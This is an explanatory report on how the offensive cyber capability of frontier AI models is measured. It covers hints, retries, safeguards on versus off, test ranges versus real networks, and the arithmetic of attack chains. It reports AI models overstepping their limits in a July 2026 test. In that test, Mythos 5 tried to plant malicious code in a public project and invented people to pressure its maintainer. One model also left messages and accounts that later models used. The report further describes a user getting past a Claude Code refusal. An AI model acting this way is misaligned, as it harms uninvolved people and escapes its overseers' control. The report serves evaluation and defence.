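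*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with an openly available set of tests. The first part contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications. Given only the application's address, GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of them. When it was also told which pages were vulnerable and the type of flaw in each, it succeeded on 33.0%. Much of the difficulty was in finding the right page, since telling the models which pages to attack raised success by up to 21.8 percentage points. Telling them the type of flaw added less.

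The second part covers attacks on eight simulated company networks. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of these tasks with no hints and 46.3% with a map and details of specific weaknesses. As in RangeBench, a map alone was of limited use to several models, which still had to work out how to get from one machine to the next.

In this second part, called "post-exploitation", the model receives only an entry address and must itself break into the machine at that address. The name can mislead readers into thinking that the model starts with a foothold. A report that described the 31.7% as success "after a foothold" would make the task sound easier than it was.

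Allowing more attempts can also raise these scores. The figures above are averages over three attempts. If a task counts as solved when any of the three succeeds, GPT-5.5's score on the network tasks rises to 43.9% without hints, almost as high as the 46.3% it averaged with the most detailed hints. A score in the mid-forties could therefore describe an attacker who has detailed information and one attempt, or one who has little information and three attempts.

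Hints can make a test more realistic if the evaluator has a particular attacker in mind. A former administrator may know the network's layout and its neglected machines, while a stranger may know only the company's web address. An evaluator concerned about both should run the test once with the information each would have.

### Internet access

AISI restricted internet access in its cyber tests because of an incident in July 2026, when models still had the same open internet access that an attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those attempts, models took actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

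In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the models' actions caused real-world harm.

AISI had not instructed the models to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. Some of the instructions also contained a mistake that led models to believe the exercise had no permitted solution. The mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, because some models behaved the same way with correct instructions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in later simulations of the incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations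 where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

A report should say what the model was allowed to do as well as what it could access. Evaluators need a rule against contacting real people, but a criminal has no such rule, so the model's score can underestimate what a criminal could do with it.

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October 2026 it was ready to resume most testing, with new internet controls and live monitoring in place. AISI's other evaluations already had detailed network controls, so the change mainly affects the cyber ranges. Scores on those ranges from before and after the change are not directly comparable, even if the range and token budget stayed the same.

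Tighter access may lower scores, but it can also remove successes that should not have counted. During the July tests, one model left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later models found and used them. Those attempts were not independent, so the usual formula for repeated attempts is unreliable for them. AISI is also adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, and fixing a broken task could raise scores.

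Suppose a newer model scores lower than an older one did before October. The newer model may be weaker, or it may have lacked something that the older one downloaded. If it scores higher, a repaired task could explain the difference, but reduced internet access can't. Rerunning the older model under the new conditions would help separate these possibilities. Where that isn't practical, any chart that spans the change should mark its date.

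Evaluators also need to check that a model's actual access matched the plan. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the error to an outside company's test environment. A report based only on the test plan would have wrongly stated that the model had no internet access.

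### Safeguards on and safeguards off

Cyber capability tests usually run without the safeguards used on released models. Anthropic calls this standard practice, and AISI does it to measure the most a model can do.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards, which makes it unusually easy to separate the model's ability from what a released product will do. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 ships without the safety classifiers (automatic filters) built into Fable 5. Only invited organisations can use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 is generally available.

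In an invented example, Mythos completes 12 of 20 attack tasks and Fable completes one. If a report gave only the first result, readers might think any subscriber could carry out most of these attacks. If it gave only the second, they might conclude that the model was bad at hacking, when the safeguards had stopped it.

The two numbers also inform different decisions. The 12 helps the developer decide how well to protect the model from theft, and it shows what the safeguards have to block. The safeguards-on result of one is more useful to a business that wants to know what an ordinary user of the product could do today. But it holds only for the requests the testers tried, and someone working hard to misuse the product might do better. A safeguards-on result should therefore include how skilled the testers were and how hard they tried to get help from the model.

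A report that says a model was tested with "safeguards off" should list which filters were off, whether the model still refused requests, and who, if anyone, can use that version. A model that has learned to refuse may still do so after the evaluator switches off the filters around it. The evaluator may also be testing a version that nobody can buy, as AISI says of the configurations in its July tests, even though Mythos 5 itself is available to some organisations.

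How an evaluator counts refusals can change the score a lot. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu and colleagues calculated Claude Opus 4.7's success rate without the 12 attempts in which it refused to continue. Jiang and colleagues counted refusals as failures. If a model refuses in 8 of 20 attempts and succeeds in 6 of the other 12, its success rate is 50% by the first method and 30% by the second. The first is closer to a measure of ability, although the model may have refused the hardest tasks or the easiest ones, and the second is closer to what a user would experience. A report that gives the number of refusals lets readers calculate both.

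A developer can also change a product's safeguards without changing the model. If Anthropic loosened Fable's filters because they were blocking too much legitimate security work, the old Fable score would no longer apply to the product, though the Mythos score would still apply to the underlying model. The safeguards-on result therefore needs its own date and a new test whenever the safeguards change.

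## Test networks compared with real ones

A model's result also depends on the network it attacks. The range-to-production gap is the difference between how a model performs in a simulated network and how it would perform against live systems.

In April 2026, AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because AISI's test ranges lacked "active defenders and defensive tooling" and had no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI repeated these limits when it later compared open-weight models with closed ones. It was equally careful in reporting that the first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed on Cooling Tower, the industrial range. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

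Real networks differ from ranges in other ways too, and some of the differences could push the result in either direction.

| Feature of a real network | Likely effect on the model's success |
|---|---|
| Active defenders | Lower |
| Detection tools | Lower if someone acts on the alerts, otherwise little change |
| A penalty for setting off alarms | Lower, especially for a model that tries many things quickly |
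| No planted flaws | Lower, because there may be no way in |
| More machines and more clutter | Unclear: more to search, but also more ways in |
| Cloud services | Unclear: strong built-in controls, but complicated permissions |
| Real users | Unclear: they may report an intruder or let one in |

### Active defenders

In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) call for tests in which defenders can detect and counter an attack. They warn that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

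In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 attack each test network first with no defenders, then with AI agents defending it.

On two simple networks, the attacker had 60 minutes to capture hidden flags. With no defender, it took all 6 flags on the smaller network and 20 of 30 on the larger one. With a defender on a single machine, it still took 4 of 6 and between 18 and 21 of 30. When every machine had its own defender, or one central defender controlled them all, the attacker took no flags.

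On the larger network, however, the defenders stopped the attack by making every server unreachable, which would also shut down a real company's business. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports no penalty for this. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) handles the problem better by penalizing defenders for their own actions as well as for the damage the attacker does. Over 134 trials, the automated defender that best limited the damage also had the highest penalty for its own actions, while human operators were best at avoiding false alerts. That study tests defenders against an attack tool called Lore, so it doesn't show how far human defenders would reduce the success of a model like Mythos Preview.

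Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two professional ranges, where they counted the machines the attacker fully controlled. One of the defenders was alias2-mini, a smaller model that can run on an organisation's own computers.

| Range | Defender | Machines taken | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company network | None (best of two sessions) | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company network | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
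| Company network | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Military exercise | None | All 15, plus one outside the original plan | About 48 h over several sessions |
| Military exercise | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
| Military exercise | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

Each defended result comes from a single run. On the company network, the attacker took 11 machines in one undefended session but only 6 in the other, because some workstations crashed. It also took 6 with a defender present, so the apparent drop from 11 to 6 could be chance. On the military range, the attacker had far more time without a defender than with one. But even in its shortest undefended session, which lasted just over four hours, it took three machines, and it took none against either defender.

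The two defenders' mistakes also show why skill matters. On the company network, Opus 4.6 changed the users' passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, so the attacker logged in to that system and read the new passwords in the logs. The smaller model noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, but it changed no passwords and eventually locked itself out. On the military range, the smaller model put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, and the attack failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

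The paper's summary says that defenders cut the attacker's success to 0–55%, but this range omits the single-machine defences, against which the attacker still took 60–70% of the flags. The paper also says one defender protected 33% of the flags, but the attacker took 20 of 30, the same number as with no defender. Most of the authors work at Alias Robotics, a security company, and the others work at the company that supplied the professional ranges.

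A report on a test with active defenders needs to describe them as carefully as the attacker. Here the defenders had a map of the network, administrator passwords for its machines and, on the professional ranges, a 30-minute head start. Many real security teams know less than this about their own networks.

### Detection tools and alarms

A detection tool stops an attack only if it detects the attack and somebody responds in time. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives some evidence about the first condition. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to attack a staging copy of its research platform, a separate version used for testing changes, which had the same defences and detection systems as the live one.

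A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. The same attack could therefore go undetected in one organisation and trigger alerts in another. The exercise did not test whether a security team would have responded quickly enough to stop the attack.

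Newer models may be improving faster at attacking than at avoiding detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers evaluations the security firm Irregular ran with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 59% of multi-stage attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On separate evasion tasks, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. If the same pattern holds on whole networks, test networks without alarms would exaggerate how much more dangerous the newer model is to an organisation that monitors its systems closely.

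An evaluator can estimate the effect of penalizing a model for setting off alerts by recording the alerts and reporting two success rates. If a model takes over a network in 6 of 10 attempts but sets off a serious alert in 4 of those 6, its success rate is 60% when nobody is watching and 20% when defenders stop every attempt that sets off a serious alert. The 20% figure could be too low, because a model told about the penalty might move more carefully. The evaluator can check this by rerunning the test with the penalty in force.

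### Planted flaws and FrontierCyber

When evaluators plant flaws in a test network, they guarantee that there is something to find. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on both planted and real flaws, as described in The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. On a planted flaw, every model scored near the maximum. On a real flaw in a large software library, which the models had not seen, all nine frontier models scored zero. Booz Allen also says that Anthropic's frontier models spotted the real flaw and that Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it, but doesn't explain how that fits with a score of zero, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

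The same test included an attack on what The Next Web calls a "defended" company network. Mythos took full control on every attempt when it started with a stolen employee credential, and it also broke in from outside without one. Booz Allen scored the attacks using security logs and intrusion sensors, but the article doesn't mention anyone responding to them. "Defended" could mean anything from a network with sensors to one with a security team on duty, and a report should specify which.

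Irregular designed the *FrontierCyber* benchmark to combine real targets with controlled conditions. The targets include phones, routers, databases and widely used software, with their normal protections wherever the test setup supports them. Irregular fixes the target, the goal and the model's starting position, including its tools, information and token budget. It plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look. The model proves success by retrieving a hidden value that it could reach only by achieving the goal.

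The benchmark also records partial progress. For example, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone and gives the model access only through the phone's browser. A browser has no legitimate way to see which apps are installed, so a model that mentions the name in its reasoning has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the goal.

Because Irregular plants nothing, it can't know in advance how hard a challenge is. It sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty and then checks those predictions against models' results.

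| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The overall improvement is large, but the difficulty labels look unreliable. Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on all three lower levels. These results don't adequately support a claim that Astra "solves 39% of hard real-world attacks", because the challenges labeled Hard may not be harder than those labeled Medium.

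Real software can also be easier to attack in a test than in normal use. Astra found a new flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. But Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which confines a successful attack to a small part of the system. In an ordinary browser, the model would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

Irregular found no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets". OpenAI also uses the word "hardened" to define the Critical level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that Astra had reached that level. The two findings may be compatible, since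 OpenAI also used its own tests and expert assessments, and a hardened system need not be "fully" hardened. Readers can't tell without knowing which protections each company meant.

### Size, clutter, cloud services and users

A larger network gives an attacker more to search. In the simple networks that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested, with no defender present, the attacker took every flag on the small and medium networks but only 8 of 25 on one large network and 20 of 30 on another. It missed ten flags on the second, which had 30 machines, because it never found the service that led to them.

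But size can help an attacker too. That network had ten web servers with the same flaw, so defending one left the other nine vulnerable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also cite a test on a university network of 8,000 machines, where a group of AI agents called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten human testers. Size alone evidently doesn't keep AI agents out, although neither example isolates its effect from other differences between networks.

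It is harder to tell a real weakness from a harmless one in a cluttered system. When AISI had models review the source code of its research platform, they produced many reports labelled "high" or "critical". Experienced engineers found that many of the problems were less serious than labelled, sometimes because another part of the code already dealt with them. This approach was the easiest to set up of the three that AISI tried, but it used the most human time because sorting through the reports took so long.

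The other two approaches, an autonomous agent and a model working with a human security researcher, found a serious weakness in the platform's cloud setup. An ordinary user could reach other users' work and data by linking five steps. One model found all five steps for less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed them. The model started with the access of an ordinary researcher, so the result applies to a dishonest employee or to someone who has taken over an employee's account. AISI gives no success rate and did not run the same attack on a comparable network without cloud services, so the study can't show whether the cloud made the attack easier or harder.

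Industrial systems differ from office networks in other ways. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, a test environment for AI in power systems and industrial control.

Users are perhaps the hardest part of a real network to reproduce. Their normal activity can hide an intruder, but they also sometimes notice one. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* ran some trials with simulated users and some without, to see how normal activity affects defenders. Measuring how often people can be tricked into helping an attacker would need a different experiment.

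### Evidence from real software

Vulnerability records from real software avoid many of these problems. Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities for 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI expected the counts to keep growing, because public records lag behind discoveries.

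Extra spending from that programme and from OpenAI's Daybreak may explain part of the rise. Separating the effect of spending from the model's effect would require running Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code, with the same budget, before any fixes.

Organisations with access to Mythos Preview were mostly impressed. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but said it found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models did the equivalent of a year of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks.

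By contrast, Mythos Preview's five reports on curl contained one low-severity flaw and four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. The maintainers nevertheless remarked on how few false alarms there were. The result doesn't rule out that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than those tools, because they had already searched the code and the flaws they found were no longer there.

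Findings like these are realistic because the software is real and nobody planted the flaws. They are not repeatable, because once the maintainers fix a flaw, the next model is tested on different code. Models are also hard to compare because, as Irregular points out, the results depend on the choice of system, the timing, the tools, the people operating the model and luck. Finding a flaw also doesn't show that an attack is possible, because the faulty code may never run in normal use or an attacker may have no way to reach it.

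DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes a British project with the same limits, in which teams from nine government organisations used AI to search their public code. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were critical, and others were already covered by existing safeguards. The teams built their own tools and changed them from week to week, so readers can't tell from the total how much of the success came from the models. The total is still useful to a government deciding whether to pay for another search.

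Epoch AI's counts also cover only flaws that people found and recorded, not flaws that attackers used. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's monthly counts of flaws that attackers used before the software's maker knew about them. The count was 22 in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. That is a worrying increase, but the counts don't show how many of these flaws were found by AI.

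### Where real networks are weaker

Ranges can also be harder to attack than real networks. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that AI can already help unskilled people break into many systems that lack security updates, or will very soon. They also saw one AI model save time and money by building on the progress a different model had made earlier against the same target. A company that has only partly cleaned up after a break-in may therefore be easier to attack than a freshly built range.

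Many real attackers don't need a software flaw. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* cites a finding by Palo Alto Networks that identity weaknesses, such as stolen passwords, played a material role in almost 90% of the intrusions it investigated. Some test networks include such weaknesses. On the company network that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used, an attacker facing no defender exploited no software flaws and used only default or reused passwords and legitimate administration tools.

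Test networks with no people in them can't test whether a model can deceive people. CSIS reports a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI as on traditionally written ones. It also describes North Korean operatives who used AI to create false identities, get through video interviews and do the work of several remote jobs at once. They entered as employees, with access their employers gave them.

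*AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers have used AI to abuse trusted business procedures and trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms in India. A model could fail on every test network in this section and still help with such a fraud, for instance by writing a convincing request to an accounts department.

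### Intrusions run largely by AI

Real intrusions avoid the gap between test and real networks, because the networks, defenders and users are all real. Recorded cases differ a lot in how much of the work people still did.

CSIS describes a single capable operator who breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, directing every stage of the attack. The operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to survey hundreds of servers and develop attacks faster. Claude Code refused at first, but the operator got around the refusal and was carrying out the attack 40 minutes later.

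AI did a larger share of the work in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. An AI agent reportedly carried out most of the tasks, from surveying targets to taking data. CSIS thinks a Chinese state-sponsored group was probably responsible. CSIS doesn't specify which tasks people did, so readers can't judge from its account whether a less skilled group could do the same. It concluded that fully autonomous attacks remained "largely aspirational", but events later in 2026 made that conclusion outdated.

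In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Moyo (2026), in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*, quotes the company's statement that an autonomous AI agent system drove the intrusion "end-to-end". The agent gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials before Hugging Face contained it. OpenAI's staff had set up the test, but the agent attacked a real company's live infrastructure, and the company's defenders found it largely with their own AI.

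In November, Google reported what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack in which AI carried out every stage of the intrusion without human involvement. Otto describes a system that compared software before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update fixed, and then wrote and launched an attack. Stolen data suggested that French media, entertainment and education websites were targets. People still had to build the system beforehand, and its settings file included instructions for the user to enter the keys that gave it access to online services.

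That system was fast but left obvious traces. It succeeded against real organisations, though it might have scored badly on a test network that penalises setting off alarms. But speed did not always produce working attacks. After two security updates for PHP, a language used to build websites, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, and most did not work.

By 17 November 2026, the public list *AI Hacking Incidents* contained 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which attackers used or probably used AI. It classes 25 as attacks that AI ran on its own, 67 as semi-autonomous and 197 as cases where AI assisted a person. The list includes scams with faked voices and video as well as network break-ins, and it grades the evidence as "confirmed" for only 146 of the attacks. It covers only attacks that somebody noticed and published, so it probably misses quiet intrusions more often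 than noisy ones.

These cases show that AI can carry out real intrusions, but they don't give a success rate to compare with a range result, because nobody outside the attacking groups knows how many attempts failed. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent looking for credentials to its cloud services, while related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. Two successes against three known targets would be a rate of 67%, but if the attackers had also tried a hundred other companies and failed, it would be about 2%.

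## Linking steps into a complete attack

An attack on a company network usually takes many steps, and most of them depend on earlier ones. An intruder who needs a password to reach the next machine must find it first. These ordered steps form an attack chain. A model can be very good at the separate steps and still rarely finish the chain.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports tests of the model without the released version's cyber safeguards. On self-contained tasks with a single objective, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 98% of the time at network attacks and 91% of the time at finding and exploiting software flaws. On long scenarios that required a complete attack, it succeeded 28% of the time.

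A gap this large between success on individual steps and success on the complete attack can arise just from multiplying the steps' success rates together. The model may also have some trouble linking steps it can do separately.

### Multiplying the steps

The chance of completing two steps is the chance of completing step 1, times the chance of completing step 2 once step 1 has succeeded. For an attack with n steps, where S₁ means success at step 1 and the vertical bar means "given":

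> P(whole attack) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

The probability of completing an attack is the product of the success rates at each step, where each rate counts only the runs that reached that step. This formula is exact for any attack that needs every step in order, but it is an approximation when the success rates are measured on separate tasks.

If every factor has the same value p, the chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps. A model that succeeds at 95% of steps would finish an attack of that length 19% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% would finish it 72% of the time. A test of single steps would show a difference of only four percentage points between them.

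A model that succeeds at each of thirteen independent steps 91% of the time would complete all of them 29% of the time, which is about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's score on complete attacks. This is only an illustration, because Irregular's single tasks are not the steps of its scenarios. To test whether having to link steps lowers the success rate, an evaluator could start the model at each step of a scenario with the earlier steps already done, multiply the success rates, and compare the product with the success rate on the whole scenario. If the rate on the whole scenario is lower than the product, having to link the steps is reducing it.

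Retries greatly raise the chance of completing the attack. The pass@k formula applies to each step, so a model with r tries passes a step with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʳ, where p is its chance of passing in one try.

| Success per try | Tries allowed per step | Chance of passing a step | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 80% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 2 | 96% | 27% |
| 80% | 3 | 99.2% | 77% |
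| 95% | 1 | 95% | 19% |
| 95% | 2 | 99.75% | 92% |
| 99% | 1 | 99% | 72% |

Retrying a failed step is much more effective than restarting the attack. With one try per step, making three attempts at the whole attack would raise the 80% model's chance of finishing from 0.08% to only 0.24%, because a model that fails at step 30 has to start again from step 1. Evaluators therefore need to report whether the model could continue from the step where it failed.

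### Where the simple calculation fails

The table assumes that each try succeeds or fails independently of the others. Real attacks break that assumption in several ways, some of which make the table's figures too high and others too low.

Failures at different steps can share a cause. Suppose a model works out the network's layout correctly in 80% of runs and then passes every step, but misreads the layout in the other 20% and fails every step. Each step has an 80% success rate, and so does the whole attack, whereas the simple calculation gives 0.08%. That calculation would also greatly overestimate the benefit of retries, which don't help this model because it repeats the same mistake.

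Early steps can also make later ones harder. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces the benchmark behind the 28% score, describes models that do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own errors. A model may also lose track of the network's real state and plan around access it doesn't have. In these cases, success rates from separate tasks are too high to use in the formula.

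The opposite can happen if nobody resets the target between attempts. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on another model's earlier progress, which left it with fewer steps to complete than a model starting from scratch.

A chain is easier to complete when the model has more than one way past an obstacle. If it can try two independent ways, each with an 80% chance of success, it succeeds 96% of the time, the same as if it had a second independent try at one of them.

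Detection can remove most of the benefit of retries. Suppose the 80% model has three tries per step. With no detection, its chance of finishing 32 steps is 77%. If one failed try in ten alerts a defender who ends the attack, the chance falls to 38%, and if half of all failed tries do, it falls to about 2%. The model's skill at each step is the same in all three cases. AISI's early ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts, so their results are closest to the 77% case.

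### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI estimates that The Last Ones takes 20 hours of expert work, which averages 38 minutes per step. The steps include stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups them into nine milestones and describes the goal as taking sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI's blog post on Mythos Preview describes the end point as "full network takeover". A report should state exactly what the last step achieves, because stealing one database and controlling every machine are different outcomes for the victim.

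The early Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 steps per run in AISI's tests and completed the attack in three of its ten runs. Those three runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged about 16 and never finished. Most of the six-step gap between the models therefore comes from the three runs that Mythos Preview completed.

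The average number of steps shows how far an attack typically gets. It is useful for tracking progress while no model can finish, since every completion rate is then zero. It can also matter to a defender, because an intruder who stops at step 18 may already have stolen passwords. The completion rate shows how often the attacker achieves their goal. Neither number can replace the other. An average of 16 steps could mean that every run stopped halfway, or that half the runs finished and the rest failed at the first step.

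Converting steps to a percentage makes them easier to mistake for a success rate. Epoch AI did this, reasonably, to combine AISI's ranges with other benchmarks, and Mythos Preview's 22 steps became 69%. A reader who saw "69% on The Last Ones" could easily think the model succeeded more than twice as often as it did. The percentage also treats all steps as equal, although some probably take an expert much longer than others.

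The later Mythos Preview checkpoint finished the range twice as often. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, the success rate per step would have to rise from 96.3% to 98.4% to raise the completion rate from 30% to 60%. A small improvement in reliability at each step can therefore double the number of completed attacks.

Cooling Tower has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security, but it was the harder range. The later checkpoint finished it half as often as it finished The Last Ones. The number of steps in a chain is evidently a poor guide to its difficulty.

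The early checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower shows why the conditional rates matter. The model got stuck in the office network and never attempted the later steps, so we can't tell from this result how much it knew about industrial equipment.

The later checkpoint's three completions show that it can carry out the industrial steps, but not how reliably. If only three of its ten runs got through the office network, it succeeded every time it reached the industrial part, but if all ten got through, it succeeded only three times out of ten. AISI could show which is true by publishing how many runs reached each step. An evaluator could also start the model in the industrial part, and the result would then apply to an attacker who had already crossed the office network.

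Epoch AI left the later checkpoint's Cooling Tower result out of its index because AISI had published the completions without the average number of steps.

### Attack trees and CyScenarioBench

A list of steps describes one route through a network, while an attack tree works backwards from the attacker's goal to everything that goal requires, including alternative routes.

Suppose the goal is to read a company's payroll database. The attacker needs a connection to the database server and a working password, which can be obtained from either of two machines. In testing, a model gets the password from the first machine in 50% of runs, gets it from the second in 40%, and makes the connection in 90%. If these outcomes are independent, the model gets a password from at least one machine with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%. The probability that it also makes the connection, and so reads the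 database, is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%.

A test of only the first machine would give 45%, and a test in which the evaluator supplied the password would give 90%. All three figures are correct for different parts of the tree, and a report that includes the tree lets readers see which part each figure covers.

Irregular uses attack trees to build CyScenarioBench. It studies real incidents to work out what the attackers decided and what limited them. It turns this into a tree that records the preconditions and skills each step requires, then builds new networks around the tree and keeps them private so that models can't have memorised them. Some scenarios include monitoring tools and simulated employees, some easier to fool than others.

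Irregular distinguishes three levels of test:

| Level | What the model must do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Carry out one action, such as writing a piece of code | No need to choose or order actions |
| Path | Complete the steps along one branch of the tree | Covers only part of an operation |
| Campaign | Carry out a whole attack, with several possible routes and setbacks | Hard to design, and less useful if the scenario leaks |

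The right level of testing depends on the claim. In OpenAI's safety framework, for example, a model can reach the Critical level through either its skill with unknown flaws or its ability to carry out complete attacks. Task-level tests on hardened systems could support a finding that a model meets the first condition, but they couldn't show that it meets the second.

The published CyScenarioBench scores count only complete runs, averaged over single attempts.

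| Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27–28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |

Epoch AI collected the scores for the Claude models, Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro in June 2026 and confirmed with Irregular that results from different developers were comparable. The OpenAI scores come from Irregular's later reports, and the set of scenarios seems to have changed slightly between those reports. Irregular counted 11 in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 in its report on GPT-6 Astra, and Sol's average fell from 28% to 27%, which is too small a change to explain Astra's lead.

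The two scores of zero give little information about what Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro can do, because a model that failed at the last step of every scenario would get the same score as one that failed at the first.

Counting a scenario as solved after a single success gives much higher figures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of 10 scenarios (90%), and GPT-5.6 Sol on 7 of 11 (64%). Sol's figure is more than twice its average success rate.

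The results for the two OpenAI models also fit what multiplication would predict. In Irregular's report on Astra, success on single tasks rose from 94% to 100% for network attacks and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, but barely changed for evasion. Success on complete attacks more than doubled. Astra failed every attempt at 2 of the 22 single tasks, and both must have been evasion tasks, since it never failed in the other two areas. Evasion may now be the weakest part of its attacks. How much that matters in CyScenarioBench depends on how many of the scenarios penalize detection.

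Irregular acknowledges that CyScenarioBench's measurements of how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse, and that it doesn't fully cover several AI agents working together. If a team of agents can check each other's work, a test with one agent may understate what an attacker could do.

### SOLVE+ and the difficulty of a chain

A completion rate means more when the reader knows how hard the attack was. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system for scoring that difficulty, usually from 0 to 10. Test designers assign the scores before any model attempts the test, based on how hard each step would be for a human.

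SOLVE+ covers six capabilities:

- vulnerability research, which means finding flaws
- exploit development, which means turning a flaw into a working attack
- intelligence gathering and reconnaissance
- operational security, which means avoiding detection
- social engineering, which means deceiving people
- planning, orchestration and operational diversity, which means holding a long operation together and using a range of tools

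The designers score the first five for each step and planning once for the whole scenario. They combine the five scores with this formula, where cᵢ is the score for one capability and n is the number of capabilities:

> Step score = ln(Σ eᶜⁱ − (n − 1))

The exponentials reflect an assumption that each extra point multiplies the difficulty by a large factor, so the hardest capability mostly determines the result. Subtracting n − 1 cancels the capabilities that a step doesn't need, since each of those scores 0 and so adds e⁰ = 1.

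Suppose a step scores 3.0 for exploit development, 1.9 for operational security and 0 for the other three. The exponentials are 20.1, 6.7 and three 1s, which add up to 29.8. Subtracting 4 leaves 25.8, whose natural logarithm is about 3.2. Having to avoid detection adds 0.2 to the difficulty. If operational security also scored 3.0, the result would be 3.7.

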